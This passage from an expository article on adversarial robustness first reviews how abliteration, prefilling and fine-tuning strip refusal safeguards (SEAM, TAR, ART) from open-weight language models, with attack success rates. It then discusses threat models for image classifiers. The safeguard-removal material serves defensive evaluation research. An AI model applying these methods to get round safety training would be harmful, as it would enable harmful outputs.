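| Requests | Safeguard | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Refusal training only | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |
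| AdvBench | Refusal training only | 5% | 10% | 97% | 99% |
| | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% | 88% |
| | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% | 43% |
| HarmBench | Refusal training only | 7% | 11% | 97% | 98% |
| | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% | 87% |
| | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% | 38% |

SEAM gave almost no protection against abliteration on AdvBench and HarmBench, and the model did not destroy itself. With one fixed form of abliteration, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 63.0% to 61.5%. An attacker could therefore get harmful answers from a model nearly as capable as before, which SEAM was supposed to prevent.

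Prefilling was weak here but worked better on some smaller models. On a small Qwen model with SEAM, it raised attack success on BeaverTails from 1% to 34%, while abliteration reached 16%. A separate evaluation, *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, also reports that attacks without training substantially increased harmful answers. It tested three models, including a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard and a model with safety built in from the first stage of training.

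### Ninety-six tries per request

The abliteration scores need careful reading. Kuo and colleagues tried 96 configurations of the attack on the 8-billion-parameter model and counted a request as broken if any of them produced a harmful answer. The 2% and 5% in the column without an attack come from no such search. The success rate on BeaverTails depends strongly on how many randomly chosen configurations the attacker tries:

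| Configurations tried | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM | 4% | 16% | 26% | 39% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 12% | 15% | 19% | 26% |

A single random configuration barely beats asking the model directly. But an attacker with his own copy of the model can make all 96 attempts and would keep the configurations that work best. This search is reasonable for a worst-case estimate, as long as he can recognise a useful answer.

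The search also gives the judge 96 chances to wrongly flag a harmless answer. If it did so 1% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would flag at least one of 96 harmless answers 62% of the time. The real effect is probably much smaller, because answers to the same request resemble one another. Even so, a fairer baseline would give the unaltered model 96 attempts at each request and count the best one.

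The results for TAR are less certain than those for SEAM because the paper's figures conflict. The October 2026 revision gives abliteration's success rate against TAR on HarmBench as 33% in the main results and 77% in an appendix. The baseline is also oddly high. With no attack, the TAR model gave harmful answers to 29% of the requests, compared with 7% for the model without TAR, so abliteration added either 4 or 48 percentage points. On BeaverTails, the success rate against TAR is 26% in one experiment and 83% in a later one with a different judge. TAR resisted abliteration better than SEAM in every comparison on this model, but the size of its advantage is unclear.

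Some of that advantage may come from a loss of ability. The model scored 47.4% on MMLU with TAR and 68.0% without it, and a weaker model is less likely to produce an answer that a judge considers harmful. Kuo and colleagues also trained their own versions of both safeguards, using a different dataset from the one originally used for SEAM. Their TAR training simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps, while Tamirisa and colleagues used 64 steps and had found that longer simulated attacks gave better protection. Kuo and colleagues also tested the refusal version of TAR, which had never been very strong.

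These doubts affect the ranking of the safeguards more than they affect the main finding. Abliteration raised SEAM's success rates by at least 70 points on all three collections, and neither the judge's mistakes nor the extra attempts seem likely to explain the whole increase.

### Adding abliteration to the training

Kuo and colleagues' proposed repair, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), follows the same idea as TAR but simulates a different attack. During training, they abliterate a copy of the model one layer at a time and keep the version in which harmful answers have become most likely. They then adjust the original parameters to make those answers less likely in the abliterated copy. With $\tilde\theta$ for the copy's parameters and $S$ for the loss on acceptable answers, the objective is

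$$\min_\theta\; -\gamma_1 \log\left(H(\tilde\theta) + \epsilon\right) + \gamma_2\,S(\theta).$$

The constants $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set the balance between resisting the attack and answering normally, and the small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the logarithm defined. As in TAR, the defender calculates the gradient of the first term at the attacked parameters and applies it to the original ones.

The first tests used Gemma3-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, and the BeaverTails requests:

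| Existing safeguard | Abliteration | Abliteration, with ART | Both attacks | Both attacks, with ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 93% | 49% | 96% | 67% |
| SEAM | 80% | 64% | 76% | 68% |
| TAR | 76% | 55% | 66% | 56% |

ART reduced attack success in every case, but roughly half or more of the harmful requests still succeeded. Against abliteration, ART worked better on its own than when added to SEAM or TAR, so the safeguards' effects don't necessarily add up. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 0% to 11% with ART alone and from 3% to 9% when it was added to SEAM, but fell from 13.5% to 5% when it was added to TAR.

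Kuo and colleagues then tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama model against both abliteration and fine-tuning. This is the experiment with the different judge.

| Safeguard | Success of fine-tuning | Success of abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 76.6% | 99% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67% |

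ART, which was not designed to stop fine-tuning, did nothing against it. TAR and ART together had the best balance, but each attack still succeeded on a large share of requests. SEAM's poor result against fine-tuning is more surprising, because SEAM was built to stop that attack. The attack mixed a small amount of harmful data with harmless examples. Wang and colleagues had also tested such mixtures, and in their hardest case SEAM kept harmfulness to 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model. The two experiments used different models, training settings and judges. The harmless examples may also have repaired the damage that SEAM relies on harmful training to cause, which would weaken the defense. Wang and colleagues had left attacks that preserve a model's abilities to future work.

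Kuo and colleagues present ART as a first step and conclude that robust safety for open-weight models will require removing harmful knowledge instead of relying on refusals. TAR's knowledge-restricting version was built for that purpose, so it would test their conclusion more directly than the refusal version they used. Removal is also hard to verify. Qi and colleagues find that methods meant to make a model "unlearn" information often leave that information easy to recover.

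## The case for and against broader threat models

Someone who wants harmful answers from an open-weight model could fine-tune it, but has no reason to if a quicker edit works. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made a similar argument about image classifiers. They reviewed well over fifty papers on defences against small changes and asked whether a real attacker would have any reason to keep the changes small.

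They sorted attackers by what they are free to submit:

| Constraint | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, altered so that nobody can see the difference | None found |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered in any way that leaves its content recognisable | Streaming a pirated boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems genuine to a person | Wearing a disguise past guards and a face-recognition camera |
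| Content-constrained input | Anything that delivers a particular content or function | Spam and malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

Small Lp budgets best fit attacks in which a person must not be able to notice the changes to the input. This is the only category of attack for which Gilmer and colleagues could find no convincing example in a real product. People watching a pirated boxing match, for instance, will put up with a cropped picture or a wide border, so the pirate doesn't need to hide his changes.

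Papers on small input changes often mention an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could instead knock the sign over or cover it with a bag, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) also finds that adversarial examples are only one method available to attackers.

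Gilmer and colleagues attacked Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network to show how little a defence against small changes may help. They altered only background pixels well away from the digit. A person could still read every digit, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack drew a line across the image at a random angle, repeating this until the network misread the digit. It took a median of six tries and required no knowledge of the network.

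An even simpler attack is to submit unaltered images until the model misclassifies one. Defences that lower accuracy on unaltered images make this easier. A CIFAR-10 network with 95% accuracy misclassifies about one in 20, while an L∞-trained network with 84% accuracy misclassifies about one in six.

### What real attackers have done

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence of how attackers behave. They found no case in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures and misuse, that involved adversarial examples or gradients. A security company also gave them data on some 9,000 web pages that its phishing detector could not classify with confidence in July 2022. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The few that the researchers examined more closely used decades-old tricks.

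This is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. The sample included only pages the detector was unsure about, so it would have missed any phishing page that someone had used gradients to make look clearly harmless. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet settle the question. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still relies on their finding when it argues that gradient attacks are impractical against systems that detect network intrusions.

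In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. The number of queries is therefore a poor measure of an attacker's effort, because it leaves out the time spent. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

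A real attacker also usually has to get past more than one model. Facebook's spam detection has four layers that mix machine learning with other methods, and spammers get no immediate feedback to learn from. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks and finds that some would not have achieved a real attacker's goal and others were carried out by academics without malice. It recommends changing the surrounding system as a cheaper way to reduce the risk.

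These findings favour defences that cover more kinds of change, but they don't show that defenders should always assume a more knowledgeable attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. Carlini and colleagues see no reason to study attackers who don't know about the defence, because resisting them doesn't show whether the defence will withstand later attacks.

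Whether a broader threat model is justified depends on whether attackers adapt. A spam filter that recognises deliberate misspellings is useful while many spammers rely on them, even if a determined spammer could get past it. Every attacker has full knowledge of an open-weight model, so a defence that depends on attackers' ignorance is hard to justify there.

### Certificates and false confidence

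A certificate avoids the problem of weak tests, but it can make a model seem more secure than it is. In the 2025 position paper *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues argue that a certificate gives the distance to the nearest input that changes the model's answer, which may differ from the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

Randomised smoothing illustrates the difference. If the most common answer wins a share $p_1$ of the votes on noisy copies and the runner-up wins $p_2$, the certified L2 radius is

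$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the amount of noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose a useless classifier answers "cat" with 75% of the votes for every image, and "dog" gets the other 25%. Then $\Phi^{-1}(0.75)$ is about 0.67 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.25)$ about −0.67, so every image gets a certificate of radius $0.67\sigma$, including all the dogs.

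An adversarial example can also have a certificate if it lies far enough inside the wrong class, so a defender can't use the certificate to tell whether someone has altered the image. The certificate may even help an attacker by ruling out a region he would otherwise have searched. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. They also worry that a company may skip other protection because of the word "guaranteed", which would make certification "security theater".

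Much of this criticism concerns how people interpret certificates. A correct prediction will stay correct if the attacker stays within the certified norm and radius. A larger certified region would cover more attackers, but it still wouldn't show whether an image had already been attacked. The criticism therefore supports making more careful claims about certificates at least as strongly as it supports broader threat models.

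### In defence of narrow threat models

Robustness claims are easier to check under a narrow threat model. Athalye and colleagues give the example of a claim of 90% accuracy against L∞ changes of up to 0.031 by an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Anyone who reduces accuracy well below 90% within those limits has refuted the claim. Robustness to any change that preserves an image's content is harder to check because, as Gilmer and colleagues concede, nobody has a formula for deciding which changes do so.

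This is a strong argument for precise attack spaces, but a precise space can be large. The Snow attack in ImageNet-UA has an exact formula even though its changes are plainly visible, and a monotone malware detector has an exact guarantee against any number of additions. Precise claims can also be hard to check. Calculating a network's exact robustness to Lp changes is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. By 2018, researchers had shown that 18 defences were less robust under the usual Lp rules than their designers had reported.

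Carlini and colleagues also argue that robustness to small changes is necessary, though not sufficient, for robustness to realistic attacks. If every change in a small space $S(x)$ is also in a larger space $T(x)$, then

$$\max_{x' \in S(x)} \ell(x') \;\le\; \max_{x' \in T(x)} \ell(x'),$$

where $\ell$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. An attacker who can make large changes can choose small ones, so a model that fails in $S$ also fails in $T$. But this applies only if the real attacker can make the small changes and can find the harmful ones. A malware author can't set each feature of a program separately, and a spammer without access to the model may never find an error that takes thousands of gradient steps to reach.

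A model can also improve against one kind of attack without becoming robust to small changes. ConvNeXt-V2-large had 0% accuracy under L∞ attack but did better on ImageNet-UA's unforeseen attacks than an L∞-trained ResNet-50. An attacker who can use both kinds of attack will still defeat it, so the inequality holds, but a defender who faces only the unforeseen attacks would be right to choose it.

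Some researchers hoped that solving the Lp problem would lead to solutions for harder ones. Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, had helped introduce it as a toy problem for that purpose. By 2018, Gilmer and colleagues thought that the best methods trained only for the Lp score and didn't generalise. Kang and colleagues' later results are more encouraging. Moderate L∞ training tripled a network's score against unforeseen attacks, but training with larger L∞ budgets then reduced it, so progress on the narrow problem helps only up to a point.

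The last argument for narrow models is that an attacker without limits defeats every defence, so researchers learn nothing from studying one. Carlini and colleagues note that such an attacker could, for example, change the model's weights or corrupt its data processing. Gilmer and colleagues agree that a useful threat model must give both attacker and defender a chance of succeeding. Even the thief in their "unconstrained" category can show a phone any face but can't rewrite its software.

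Whether an attacker is unreasonable depends on how people use the model. In 2019, defences against adversarial examples did not cover attackers who change the model's weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do this, so a threat model that excludes it leaves out something ordinary users of these models can do.

Narrow threat models are easiest to justify when security isn't the purpose. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. A deliberate search might find one, which makes it useful even if no attacker exists. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that researchers present much of the work on small changes to inputs as a contribution to machine learning rather than to security.

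Broader threat models are also of little use if the tests are weak. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) warn that research on language models could repeat the history of weakly tested image defences. In an October 2025 re-test of published language-model defences, adaptive attacks got past most of them.

### What breadth costs

Adding an attack type usually means running another search on every training image, and the number of tests grows even faster. Combining two of MultiRobustBench's nine attack types in one image would add 14,400 attacks (36 pairs, each with 20 × 20 combinations of strength) to the existing 180. The list can also never be complete, because nobody can include an attack that doesn't exist yet. Tramèr and Boneh also proved that for some data no classifier can resist two kinds of change at once.

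The loss of ordinary accuracy is easier to weigh. Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about how much it matters. He argued that assuming an attacker is always present is too pessimistic and assuming one never is would be too optimistic, so the defender should estimate how often attacks will occur. Let $q$ be the share of inputs that an attacker has altered. A model with accuracy $c$ on unaltered inputs and $r$ under attack has an overall accuracy of $(1-q)c + qr$. Replacing model A with a more robust model B therefore pays off when

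$$q > \frac{c_A - c_B}{(c_A - c_B) + (r_B - r_A)}.$$

Gilmer and colleagues include a comparison in which one defence was worth using only if attackers altered at least 7.1% of the inputs. Applying the formula to earlier CIFAR-10 results gives very different answers for different kinds of breadth:

| Change of defence | Points lost on unaltered images | Points gained under attack | Break-even share of attacked inputs |
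|---|---|---|---|
| From none to L∞ training | 11.0 | 43.1 | 20% |
| From L∞ training to L∞ and L1 (E-AT) | 1.0 | 34.5 | 3% |
| From joint training on four attacks to perceptual training (PAT) | 12.4 | 6.4 | 66% |

The attacks differ between rows, and in the last two rows the attacker picks the most effective one for each image. Adding a second norm to an already robust network reduces accuracy only slightly. Moving from joint training to PAT loses much more accuracy than it gains unless most inputs come from attackers, although this calculation leaves out PAT's resistance to attacks missing from the test.

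The formula also gives all errors equal weight. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the gain counts ten times as much, and PAT's break-even share falls to 16%. A narrow defence may therefore suit a photo album but not a system that controls access to a building.

### Recovering from a new attack

If no model can resist every future attack, a defender can plan to recover from the ones it fails to resist. Dai, Xiang and colleagues call this adversarial resilience. Let $K(t)$ be the set of attack spaces that the attacker knows at time $t$. The set can only grow, because an attacker who has learned an attack can always use it again. Let $L(M, K)$ be the error of model $M$ under the attacks in $K$. If a new attack appears at time $t'$, a resilient defence must satisfy

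$$L(M_{t'}, K(t)) \le \delta_k \;\text{ for } t < t', \qquad L(M_{t'}, K(t')) \le \delta_u, \qquad L(M_{t'+\Delta t}, K(t')) \le \delta_k.$$

The defender tolerates error of up to $\delta_k$ on known attacks and up to a higher threshold, $\delta_u$, on a new attack. The recovery time $\Delta t$ is how long the defender has to bring error on the new attack down to $\delta_k$. Error on unaltered inputs must stay within a third threshold, $\delta_c$, throughout.

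Suppose the operator of an image filter sets $\delta_k$ at 40%, $\delta_u$ at 70% and $\Delta t$ at seven days. If a new attack raises the filter's error from 35% to 65%, the filter has not yet failed. The operator has a week to produce a model that errs on at most 40% of attacked images, whether the attack is old or new.

The week begins when the attacker first uses the attack, which may be long before the operator notices it. If detection takes five days and retraining and testing take another three, he misses the deadline. He also has to find the altered images and label them correctly, and may have to rely on reports from users. Dai and colleagues define an easier version, continual adaptive robustness, in which the defender learns the details of each new attack and can generate his own training examples. In practice, he might have to wait for someone to publish the attack.

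Retraining can be fast. Croce and Hein made an L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network robust to several norms in about eight minutes. But Jiang and Singh found that even one pass of training on a new norm could remove much of a network's existing robustness, which might push its error on old attacks above $\delta_k$. The defender must also meet the same threshold for every attack on a list that can only grow.

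Resilience doesn't remove the need for breadth, because the model still needs protection until it is updated. The best model in MultiRobustBench was only 3.30% accurate against its worst attack. If that attack were new, $\delta_u$ would have to be about 97%, leaving the model almost unprotected during the recovery period. A week of poor spam filtering can be tolerable, but the same delay could be disastrous where a single successful attack does permanent harm.

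Resilience also depends heavily on whether the attacker adapts to each update. Gilmer and colleagues observe that a defender has a large advantage when the attacker must commit to a method first, because the defender can train on examples of it. The defender loses that advantage if the attacker designs a new attack for every updated model. Resilience is therefore most promising against attackers who reuse an attack on a large scale, as many spammers do.

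### Measuring robustness at every budget

A tester who uses only Lp norms can still avoid depending on one budget. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) tested 30 defended networks by searching for the smallest change that fooled each one on each of 1,000 images. The sizes of these changes give a curve of robust accuracy at every budget. They plotted this curve for each of four norms (L0, L1, L2 and L∞).

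The networks' ranking often depended on the budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 budget, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places. At the usual L2 budget of 0.5, one L∞-trained network was 70.3% accurate and Maini and colleagues' network was 58.9% accurate, but their order reversed at larger budgets.

To rank networks without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues compare each one with an imaginary network that does as well on every image as the best network in the test. If $\rho_f(\varepsilon)$ is the robust accuracy of network $f$ at budget $\varepsilon$, and $\rho^*(\varepsilon)$ that of the imaginary network, the Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is

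$$\mathrm{DOI}(f) = \frac{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \rho_f(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \rho^*(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\max}$ is the budget at which even the imaginary network gets nothing right. The area under each curve equals the average size of the smallest successful change. For example, if fooling network A takes changes of 2 and 6 on two images, and fooling network B takes 4 and 3, the imaginary network needs 4 and 6. The averages are 4, 3.5 and 5, so A scores 80% and B scores 70%.

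The next table shows the CIFAR-10 network with the highest DOI in each norm, followed by Maini and colleagues' network.

| Trained against | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 72.2% | 17.3% | 19.9% | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| L1 | 63.4% | 81.9% | 73.9% | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| L2 | 50.1% | 64.1% | 82.0% | 54.5% | 50.1% |
| L∞ | 36.0% | 25.5% | 54.2% | 87.7% | 25.5% |
| L1, L2 and L∞ | 64.6% | 60.0% | 60.4% | 45.6% | 45.6% |

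Each specialist led in its own norm, but the L0 and L∞ specialists did badly in the others. Training against three norms gave fairly even results, yet the L2-trained network had the highest minimum score of the 20 networks. This shows that a defender can't judge how broad a defence is from the list of attacks used in training. It doesn't show that L2 training is generally better than joint training, because the networks also differ in design and training method.

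The index covers only gradient-based attacks within Lp norms, so it can overrate models that mask their gradients, and it leaves out rotations and stickers. Adding a stronger network to the test can lower the other networks' scores. The curves may also extend to budgets at which an attacker could change what the image shows, and there the index would give a model a higher score for keeping its original prediction.

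The fullest test runs a network up to 12,000 times per image in each norm, or up to 48 million times for 1,000 images and four norms. Scionis and colleagues suggest starting with 4,000 runs per image in each norm. More searching can only lower a network's curve, so a tester can reject a new network early if its curve is already below an existing network's.

### An evaluation procedure

A tester can combine these ideas without trying to cover every conceivable attack:

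1. Write down what the attacker can change, what he knows and how often he can try. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 20 independent attempts succeed at least once 64% of the time. A website that bans people after one failed attempt faces a much weaker attacker than the owner of a downloaded model.
2. Test a ladder of attackers, starting with the cheapest. The first submits ordinary inputs until one fails, the second makes random changes, and the third uses the model's answers to improve his attempts. The fourth knows the model and its defence and searches the stated attack space. The last uses kinds of change that the designers held back from training.
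3. Compare the results for signs of a weak test. If one attacker can do everything another can and more, the model should never score higher against him. Gilmer and colleagues call such a result "hardness inversion", and it usually means that the stronger attack got stuck.
4. Report the score for each attacker, the worst score and, where possible, the union accuracy.
5. State which attackers the test left out and why.

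Suppose a model's accuracy against five attacks is 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% and 5%. The average is 73%, but an attacker who can use the fifth attack will reduce accuracy to 5%. If he can also choose the best attack for each input, accuracy may fall further. A second model that scores 70% against all five has a lower average but is far safer against anyone who can choose among them. The average is the better guide only if the five attacks occur equally often and attackers can't switch between them.

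The exclusions in step 5 should be as specific as the claim. The designer of an image filter might report 60% accuracy against L∞ changes of up to 8/255 by an attacker with full knowledge of the model, and add that he didn't test rotations, stickers or combinations of the two. A customer whose users can upload rotated pictures would then know to test those before relying on the filter.
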